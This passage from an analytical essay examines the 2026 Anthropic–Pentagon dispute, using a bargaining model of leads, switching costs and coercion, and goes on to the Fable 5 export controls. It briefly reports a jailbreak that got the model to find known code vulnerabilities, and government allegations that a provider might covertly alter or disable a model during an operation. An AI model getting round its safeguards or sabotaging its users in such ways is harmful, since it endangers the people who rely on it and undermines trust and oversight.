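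The talks stalled over the holidays, partly because Amodei was ill, and Michael wrote on January 14 to restart them. By then Hegseth had issued his "any lawful use" memorandum, so conceding to Anthropic would have meant making an exception to a published policy. Amodei also committed himself publicly. In January he published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled totalitarianism, and on February 12 he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

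The emails stayed polite. In one, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduced part of a February 15 message in which Amodei wrote that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". Both men seem to have thought better wording could still solve the problem.

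A separate argument concerned the US operation in Venezuela in January, in which a contractor's software used Claude. An Anthropic executive commented on this to the contractor. Michael later wrote that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" even though its existing terms clearly permitted that use. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

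On those facts, the incident amounts to a supplier asking a question, though officials who depended on that supplier could also have heard a warning. Michael has described a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic was and saw the risk of losing access, according to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. This is a fear of hold-up, and it grows as Anthropic's lead over other labs widens.

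Amodei's behavior does not fit that fear well. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong supplier. A company planning to exploit its customer's dependence would make leaving harder, but this offer would have reduced the switching cost, *c*, and with it Anthropic's leverage. The offer also signaled that Anthropic preferred losing the contract to dropping the two bans. Anthropic kept to this position in its appeal, where its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepted that the Pentagon "may choose its contractors" and negotiate its own terms. But help with leaving is of limited use to a buyer that does not yet have a good alternative.

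### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei and Heck on February 24. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised those concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

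He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's affiliates, or any other agency. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

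It is hard to explain all of this with one value of *g*. A buyer with many good alternatives can leave and has no reason to compel anyone, so a buyer that considers compulsion has probably concluded that leaving would hurt. One official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

Negotiators routinely exaggerate their alternatives, so Hegseth's remark about other vendors is weak evidence of how good those vendors were. The official's remark is more informative because it undercut the Pentagon's own position, although the official was anonymous. Michael has since said much the same on a podcast, where he described the Pentagon as "single-threaded on this one vendor" and said he needed time to bring in others. His memory is imperfect, since he recalled Hegseth giving Anthropic a week when it had three days. But the most plausible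 reading is that officials thought Anthropic's lead was large in February and expected it to shrink. In the model, expecting the lead to shrink gives the government a reason to delay and the lab a reason to settle early.

Anthropic also had reason to doubt that giving in would help. The government later argued in court that, whatever the contract allowed, Anthropic could secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral judgments. The judge took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment just by accepting the Pentagon's terms. That reading may be too strong, since Hegseth had offered to let Anthropic avoid punishment by accepting them, and lawyers often add justifications later. Still, a threat is less likely to win agreement if the target suspects that agreeing won't end it.

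### One phrase about bulk data

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that he called it the department's "prerogative" to choose other contractors, but hoped the "substantial value" of Anthropic's technology would make it reconsider. In the model's terms, he was telling the Pentagon that *g* exceeded *s*. Michael responded by publicly calling him a liar with a God complex.

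The two sides may have been much closer in private. In a memo to employees the next day, which later leaked, Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's current terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He said the phrase "exactly matched this scenario we were most worried about" and found the request "very suspicious", according to the extract in techyes' *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal*.

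If Amodei's account is accurate, the Pentagon was ready to sign a contract with restrictions, despite Hegseth's public statements, and the two sides still disagreed about only one use. The request does not prove that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance of Americans, because intelligence agencies also analyze foreign data in bulk, and a cautious lawyer might strike a phrase broad enough to interfere with that. But Amodei wrote the memo within hours of the break, and it gives only Anthropic's side. In it he also accused OpenAI, which had just announced its own Pentagon agreement, of "safety theater". Michael says the talks ended when Anthropic pulled out on the Thursday.

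### Designated and "very close"

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

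Trump gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth likewise said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. So Claude was much harder to replace in some parts of the government than in others, and probably hardest at the Pentagon, where officials were angriest.

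After the announcement, Michael completed a four-page memorandum on March 2 calling Anthropic "an unacceptable national security threat". He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role, and used the talks for publicity, and when its leadership questioned the use of Claude. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. Heck said that nobody had raised this last concern during the negotiations. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received his letter on March 4.

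That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei to say he had reviewed Anthropic's latest contract draft with his lawyers. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he hoped the new language would work because he was "running out of time". On March 5, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei had resumed talks with Michael.

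Both sides have used the continued talks as evidence. The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for its speech. The district court, which ruled for Anthropic, thought officials were pursuing a deal and a public punishment at the same time, and might have quietly signed once the punishment was done. The email makes it harder to believe that Michael considered Anthropic a saboteur. It is weaker evidence that a deal was close, because Michael might not have been able to get Hegseth's approval. Later that month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been "within inches" of a deal, and that some federal leaders privately wanted Claude for warfighting and cyber defense. But the report also described Hegseth's bottom line as "all lawful uses".

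The model fits worst here because it treats the government as one buyer with one value of *s*. Michael, who was working on contract wording, may have seen little downside to a narrow restriction. The downside would have been much larger for Hegseth because he had announced a policy for every supplier and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto.

The emails also don't show how large the lead was. A buyer's refusal shows only that it preferred to refuse, which could mean that *g* was small or that *g* was large but *s* was larger. If the Pentagon had named a price at which it would have accepted the two bans, that would have helped distinguish these cases, but the published accounts mention no such offer.

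### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Most of the losses Anthropic alleged would come from customers other than the Pentagon. The company told the district court that if the full set of measures stood, it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had already switched from Claude to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defense. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. Defense contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. The government did not dispute that contractors had reacted this way.

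The figure of billions of dollars is a forecast Anthropic made while asking for urgent relief. It assumes that the measures would last and that customers would interpret them broadly. A preliminary injunction on March 26 limited the immediate effects. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in canceled contracts, which the judges called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

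The refusal also won Anthropic some customers. Claude passed ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures cited in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026). Those downloads probably brought in far less money than the business at risk. The Decoder reported that some investors were frustrated with how Amodei had negotiated, and that one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". But it had become harder for him to back down, because a visible retreat would have alienated employees and the new users who had come because he refused.

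## How large was the lead, and how quickly could the government switch?

In early 2026 Anthropic's effective lead was probably large on the Pentagon's classified networks and much smaller elsewhere in the government. Most of that lead seems to have come from access rather than Claude being a better model. The Pentagon said that removing Claude took about seven months.

### Who was on the classified networks

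In mid-February, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, where it ran through Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available on unclassified systems. In March, CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* still described Anthropic as the only AI company with models on classified systems.

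This seems to conflict with Microsoft's earlier approval to offer OpenAI's models at the highest classification level, but approval does not mean that anyone used them. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* more cautiously described Claude as the only large language model publicly known to be operating there, so some agency may have been using a rival model without disclosing it.

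Anthropic was alone on the classified networks partly because clearance is slow and partly because it had been more willing than OpenAI or Google to do classified work. OpenAI told Axios that such work would require a new or modified agreement. Executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Amodei's concerns, and both companies had reason to fear a revolt by their engineers. In 2018 Google left Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, after a damaging internal fight.

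A source told CBS News that Claude's main task there was to sift through intelligence reports, summarize them and find patterns faster than an analyst could. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that it worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of existing software and could not launch a weapon.

Several good models can summarize a report, which suggests that the military could in principle have replaced Claude. But the United States was at war with Iran, and Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day. Switching tools while working at that pace is disruptive even if the new one is just as good.

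### How much better was Claude?

The most relevant evidence for February comes from users. People in the federal government widely regarded Anthropic's models as more capable than rival ones, according to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Air Force Times. One IT contractor called Claude "the best" and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

Such opinions reflect users' familiarity with a model as well as its quality. When the Pentagon later tested several models, it found that they responded differently to the same prompts, and that adapting the prompts to each model improved results, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Someone who had spent a year learning to prompt Claude would probably get worse results at first from an equally good rival.

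Benchmarks give a rough idea of how close the labs are now. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anybody can download and run. Raschka calculated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Any closed model that scores above Kimi must be closer to the front than that, so if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have one, the leader is less than three months ahead of the other two.

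Michael gave a similar estimate. In May he said he expected rivals to release models with "similar capabilities" to Anthropic's best every month or two, The Star reported. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and some experts thought Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, was far ahead at the time.

Open-weight models also give a government a minimum fallback, because a lab cannot take back a model the government has already downloaded. But the Pentagon is unlikely to run a Chinese model on classified networks, and Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Even with Chinese models included, open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by the research group Epoch AI (2026).

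All these figures can misstate the gap for military work, which makes months of lag a poor proxy for *g*. The cybersecurity lag is about twice the overall one, so an average may understate what a cyber command would lose by switching. A model from last spring may be good enough for summarizing intelligence reports, and a lead on harder problems would be worth little there.

Military users may not have the newest models. In August, a source told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil offered an earlier version of ChatGPT, 5.4 Terra. If one lab's models reach military networks a few months faster than another's, that could matter more than the gap between their latest releases. Average scores are also a poor measure of rare failures. A person familiar with the labs' negotiations asked in Axios whether even a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behavior might be too high if the result could be catastrophic.

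Civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster than the Pentagon did, although both had access to the same commercial rivals. This is the best evidence that access mattered more than quality. The comparison is imperfect because civilian agencies weren't fighting a war and because blocking a model is easier than replacing it. On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling employees to "identify potential alternatives", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But if Claude had been far better than its rivals for ordinary office work, more civilian agencies would probably have asked for time to switch.

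### What the Pentagon had to replace

Officials knew before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic that dropping the company would be hard. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), one said that the Pentagon would need "an orderly replacement" if it did so. Another conceded a few days later that the process of leaving Anthropic would be massively disruptive.

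Most of the switching cost, *c*, came from everything around the model rather than the model itself. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones".

Some of the delay in switching came from the approval process. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, had helped the military adopt chatbots. He told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

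Software built on Claude also made switching harder. Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, included prompts and workflows created with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the platform, according to Air Force Times. Its Maven-related contracts were potentially worth more than $1 billion, so it had good reason to rebuild quickly. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. One official said that some staff had already gone back to doing such work by hand in Excel.

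Users also had to learn a new model's mistakes. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, worried that it would rise slightly early in the transition. People would keep checking for Claude's errors while its replacement made different ones. This risk would not appear in any budget, and it could be the most serious risk of switching models used in targeting.

### From the removal order to October

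Hegseth's six-month phase-out would have ended on August 27. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 2. She also told contractors to stop using them on Pentagon work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). To get one, a unit had to show that the work was critical to a mission and that no viable alternative existed.

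The Pentagon did not yet have a replacement for Anthropic's products. On March 17 its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Davies issued a second memo on April 2 that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found the two memos almost identical, except that the new one left out the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply chain risk. The likely reason for the omission is the March 26 injunction, which blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to move to other AI providers. An order without the risk finding could therefore pass as an ordinary choice of supplier.

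Some of the delay was bureaucratic. The Air Force took until May 21 to issue its implementing order, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on July 9 and gave them until August 1 to report any use of Anthropic's products and until September 1 to remove them. Breaking Defense noted that even the reporting could be difficult, because software companies build on one another's products and a user may not know that an application depends on Claude.

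Some people also delayed on purpose. Pentagon staff told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. The technical work therefore probably needed less than the seven months. But that figure may understate how hard the switch would be for a less determined buyer, since few buyers would order their entire organization to drop a supplier during a war.

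On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported the same figure from the same remarks, so it is not independent confirmation. Michael did not define the 90%. It could refer to programs, users or the amount of computing, and the percentage could be very different for each.

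The BBC's sources contradicted him about Maven, the most important system, saying that Claude was still in it in late September. In October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude.

Both accounts of Maven could be partly true. Palantir might have made another model the default in the spring and kept Claude for workflows it had not yet rebuilt, or some commands might have switched before others. Michael had a political reason to say the switch was finished, while the BBC's sources may have known only part of a large system. If Claude was still in use anywhere, Maven is a plausible place, because the exemption rule favored work that was critical and hard to move. The October statement also may not cover every part of the Pentagon. The district court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos in the spring.

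Even if some use continued into the autumn, the switch was faster than Saunders had expected. He was describing the normal certification process, which the government can speed up.

### Did the military lose performance?

Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster" than both. This differs sharply from what contractors told Reuters in March, although Grok could be both fast and inconsistent.

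The comparison may also have been uneven. A department phasing out Claude presumably took few new versions of it, so Maven users may have been comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude from the previous winter. If so, they could have been right to prefer ChatGPT even if OpenAI had not overtaken Anthropic, and their preference would show that a government can shrink a lab's lead on government networks by declining new versions.

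The Pentagon's tests could have settled some of this, but a senior official would not share measurements or interim rankings. The tests began at the start of March with 25 "power users", people in five military commands around the world who already relied heavily on AI. They tried models from OpenAI and Google, among others, on a platform separate from Maven. The official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star, that some users had expected to prefer Anthropic but had resisted the alternatives less than the Pentagon feared. This is some evidence that the replacements were usable, but users might not object much even to a noticeably worse model, especially when, as one official told Reuters, "no one wants to end their career over this".

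Another official made the opposite complaint to Vincent in September. The official pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's tools for the difference. GenAI.mil had no programming interface, did not let the official build agents and could not work inside an email inbox. Giving GenAI.mil users Claude under the same limits would probably have recovered only a small part of the lost time. GenAI.mil is also separate from the classified systems that Claude was leaving, so the complaint is weak evidence about the migration.

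On this evidence, the Pentagon probably lost a lot of productivity in the spring, when people were rebuilding workflows and searching data by hand. By September the lasting loss was probably small for most tasks, though outsiders have little besides Michael's account to support that.

### What Michael thought the mistake was

Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. If that model had been Gemini or another that "hadn't kept up with the frontier", he said, soldiers would have been stuck with a worse model than the government could have bought. He wanted several models on the networks because the leader changes every month, "maybe every week".

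This is a good argument even for someone who sides with Anthropic on the restrictions, but acting on it also weakens every supplier's bargaining position. Once the Pentagon has cleared a second lab, connected its models and learned how they fail, it can skip most of those steps in a later switch. The government therefore incurs much of *c* only once, and each later negotiation starts from the lower figure.

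In the bargaining example with the rival at 92, connecting the rival in advance reduces *g* from 13 to 9. With an equal split of the gains, the price of an unrestricted model falls from 6.5 to 4.5, so the government saves 2 on each purchase. The labs that accepted the Pentagon's terms face this pressure too, since each is now easier to replace.

The change is worse for Anthropic because switching costs now count against it. If Claude is worth 100, the rival already in place is worth 92, and bringing Claude back would cost the government 5, Claude's advantage is only 100 − 92 − 5 = 3, down from 13 when it was the installed model. Although neither model has changed, a restriction that reduced Claude's value to the government by 10 would have been acceptable before the migration but not after it.

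Using several suppliers creates more work for the Pentagon, which has to test and approve each new model from each lab, adapt prompts for it and keep users familiar with its faults. The Pentagon also has less choice than the number of companies suggests. Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, listed OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI. Only OpenAI, Google and xAI had held one of the Pentagon's 2025 frontier awards, and Microsoft and Amazon also supply the clouds on which other labs' models run.

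Having more suppliers also cannot make up for a large gap in quality. If the best of the connected rivals were worth 85 instead of 92, the leader's effective lead would be 16 even with a switching cost of 1, and the government would still do better to accept a restriction that reduced the leader's value by 10. The top closed labs are apparently within about three months of one another, so a lab would have to rebuild a lead of that size with each new model.

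## When does a lead invite coercion instead of deterring it?

When a government can only accept a lab's restriction or leave, a larger lead always helps the lab. But if the government can also threaten the lab, a larger lead makes coercion more tempting, because an unrestricted model is worth more, and also riskier, because losing the supplier does more harm if the threat fails.

### Adding coercion to the model

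The following extension again uses invented numbers for illustration. Coercion reduces the government's payoff by *k*, which covers lawsuits, political trouble and the effort of carrying out the threat. With probability *q*, the lab gives in and supplies its model without the restriction. Otherwise the relationship ends and the government has to use the rival's model. The lab will not drop the restriction voluntarily, and it charges nothing, which is close to what the Pentagon had committed to pay.

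If switching to the rival counts as 0, the restricted model is worth *g* − *s* to the government and the unrestricted one is worth *g*. Coercion therefore brings *qg* − *k* on average. The net gain from coercion is that amount minus the best result the government could get without it:

- When *g* is below *s*, the government would otherwise leave and get 0, so the net gain is *qg* − *k*.
- When *g* is above *s*, it would otherwise accept the restriction and get *g* − *s*, so the net gain is *s* − (1 − *q*)*g* − *k*.

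Suppose *s* is 10, *q* is 0.5 and *k* is 2:

| Effective lead (*g*) | Best result without coercion | Average result of coercion | Net gain from coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | −2 |

A government is most tempted to coerce the leading lab when the lab's lead about equals the cost of the restriction. The lab's model isn't worth a confrontation when the lead is below 4, and the government has too much to lose when it is above 16. A lab whose lead grows from 4 to 10 is therefore more likely to be threatened, even though its product is better.

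When the lab's lead is between 10 and 16, a government without coercive powers would accept the restriction, but one that has them does better by threatening the lab. With these numbers, a lab therefore needs a lead of 16 to be safe from threats, while a lead of just over 10 would be enough for an ordinary customer to accept the restriction.

The result depends on the assumed price, because a lab that charges the full market value of its lead gives the government a second reason to coerce it. Suppose the two sides would split the gains from a restricted deal equally, and successful coercion would get the government the model for free. At a lead of 20, the restricted deal then leaves the government only 5, while coercion still brings 8. The net gain from coercion is 3 instead of −2, and it stays at 3 however large the lead becomes.

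### When a large lead stops protecting the lab

The protection at the bottom of the table comes entirely from the risk that the lab will walk away. If the law could compel the lab to supply its model, *q* would be 1, and the net gain would be *s* − *k*, or 8, at every lead above 10.

Hegseth tried to move *q* in that direction by threatening to use the Defense Production Act. The next section discusses whether the act legally reaches that far. But compulsion probably works better on an existing model than on future ones. The Pentagon already had a working copy of Claude but not the next version, and a company working under orders may not assign its best engineers to building it.

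A large lead also protects less if a government loses more from the restriction as models improve. This is plausible for both of Anthropic's bans, since a government gives up more when the model it can't use for these purposes could watch everyone or fly a drone reliably. Suppose *s* is always 80% of *g*. The net gain from coercion then rises from 1 at a lead of 10 to 4 at 20 and 10 at 40. If *s* is only 40% of *g*, coercion is never worthwhile. Coercion can be worthwhile only if *s*, as a share of *g*, exceeds 1 − *q*, the chance that coercion fails.

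A government could become less tolerant of a lab even if the lab's lead over its rivals stays the same. If every lab improves equally, *g* might stay at 16 while *s* rises from 10 to 16, which would raise the net gain from coercion from 0 to 6.

### Punishing one lab to discipline the rest

A government that buys from several labs may also care what the others learn from how it treats one of them. Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) explains why this motive is harder to justify than it seems. A chain has shops in 20 towns, and a local competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the market, but it might deter competitors in later towns. In the last town, there are no later competitors to deter, so the chain will not fight. Everyone can foresee this, so the chain has no reason to fight in the nineteenth town either, and the same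 reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Selten thought real managers would fight anyway, which is why he called the result a paradox.

Kreps and Wilson proposed a solution in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). If competitors believe there is even a small chance that the chain prefers price wars, a chain that dislikes them will still fight early on to maintain that belief. Most competitors then stay out until near the end.

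A government facing a series of labs resembles the chain. Suppose punishing one lab is worth 5 because the others become more compliant, whether or not the first lab gives in. Adding 5 to each row of the table makes coercion worthwhile at all four leads, even at a lead of zero, where the government does not need the lab. This motive also explains why a government might punish a lab that has already refused. Doing so gets nothing more from that lab, so the benefit has to come from elsewhere.

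Making an example of a supplier could also hurt the government, because other labs may do less government work or charge more for the risk. Trade associations for government contractors told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process". That fear might lead a contractor to accept the next clause it is offered or to look for other customers.

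### What was the blacklisting for?

The threats of February 24 fit a wish to capture a valuable model, because Hegseth offered to spare Anthropic if it accepted his terms.

The designation itself fits this motive less well. It excluded the supplier that officials had said they needed, and Hegseth called the decision "final". Michael's "very close" email shows that somebody at the Pentagon still wanted Claude, but a government interested only in getting the model would have done better to keep the designation as a threat while the drafts were converging.

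The district court thought the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", partly because Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before the Pentagon had begun the formal process of finding a risk. The judge thought this order made little sense except as a quick public lesson. The ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic also suggests this motive, since it did little to protect military systems. The Pentagon's record also didn't describe any milder measure it had considered.

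The court also found that the government was punishing Anthropic for what it had said. In his memorandum, Michael faulted the company for its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused it of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement, and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". The judge found no sign that the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic before the dispute became public. In his leaked memo, Amodei also suspected that the company was treated this way partly because it had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation.

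The government replied that the measures were not a response to speech. Amodei had advocated AI safety for years without being punished, and the measures came only after Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions. The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. The February 24 meeting gives this argument some support, because Hegseth tied his threats to the contract and not to anything Amodei had published. The D.C. Circuit majority later accepted that the contract term was the reason for the measures.

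The timing doesn't show whether Anthropic was punished for refusing the terms or for criticizing them publicly, because it did both in the same statement. By then newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks. Most likely, Hegseth made the threats to get Claude on better terms, and anger at Anthropic's publicity then shaped how broad and how public the punishment was. If so, other labs could have concluded either that they should accept the clause or that they should refuse it quietly.

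The blacklisting is therefore poor evidence of how far ahead Anthropic was. A government that wants to set an example or punish a critic can have reason to coerce a lab regardless of the size of its lead.

### Mythos and the return of the agencies

Less than six weeks after the blacklisting, Anthropic had something new that the government wanted. On April 7 it announced Project Glasswing, which would use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. According to the district court, Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos. It later gave government partners access and committed resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers.

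On April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, in talks that the ruling describes as "productive and constructive". According to news reports from about that time, which the court cited, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use the model. The National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun deploying it, though NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks before.

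The government gave the court no evidence explaining why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. The March 26 injunction removed one obstacle by blocking Trump's order to the agencies, but it did not require them to work with the company again. The simplest explanation is that Mythos was very good at finding software flaws and officials wanted them found.

The lead seems to explain this, though the restrictions hardly limited this use of the model. An agency that uses a model to repair software loses almost nothing by promising not to run autonomous weapons with it. In the example, a lead of 20 and a loss of only 2 from the restriction give a net gain from coercion of −10, so the government should accept the deal. The restrictions mattered more for the Pentagon's other work, where it kept removing Claude. Mythos therefore shows that a new lead can bring the government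 back to a lab it has denounced, but it is much weaker evidence that a lead can make the government accept a restriction it objects to.

### The June export controls

In June the government used a different power, for a different stated reason. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse in hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5 anywhere, including the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

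Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

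In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of one. By the company's account, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that no lab can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every lab would halt almost all new releases.

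The two accounts are compatible. A jailbreak is one way a foreign intelligence service could get hacking help from a public model, even if this jailbreak was minor. It is still unclear why officials thought the jailbreak justified such a drastic order. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking for the restrictions to be lifted.

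Some observers suspected that the February quarrel was the real reason for the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and said it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said that a jailbreak report from Amazon had apparently prompted the decision, and that it was hard to tell whether the motive was safety or "an attempt to crush a company it dislikes".

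Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments come from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. He acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said none had to.

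The best evidence of the government's motive is what it asked for in return. According to DW (2026), Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. None of these commitments concerns autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. If the administration had wanted to use the export controls to make Anthropic drop its bans on those uses, this was an obvious time to try. The order was probably about security, as Lutnick said, although hostility between the administration and Anthropic may have made officials more inclined to act before asking questions.

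The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on the models in stages. On June 26 it let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Lutnick then withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" in a post quoted by Fox Business (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by July 1.

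It is hard to say who gave way. The shutdown cut off a product that, by Anthropic's count, served hundreds of millions of people. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) called the shutdown "deeply jarring" for developers. Such popularity raises *k*, because the government has to answer to everyone who loses the product. But Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls and obtained promises about future models.

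### GPT-5.6 and the pre-release framework

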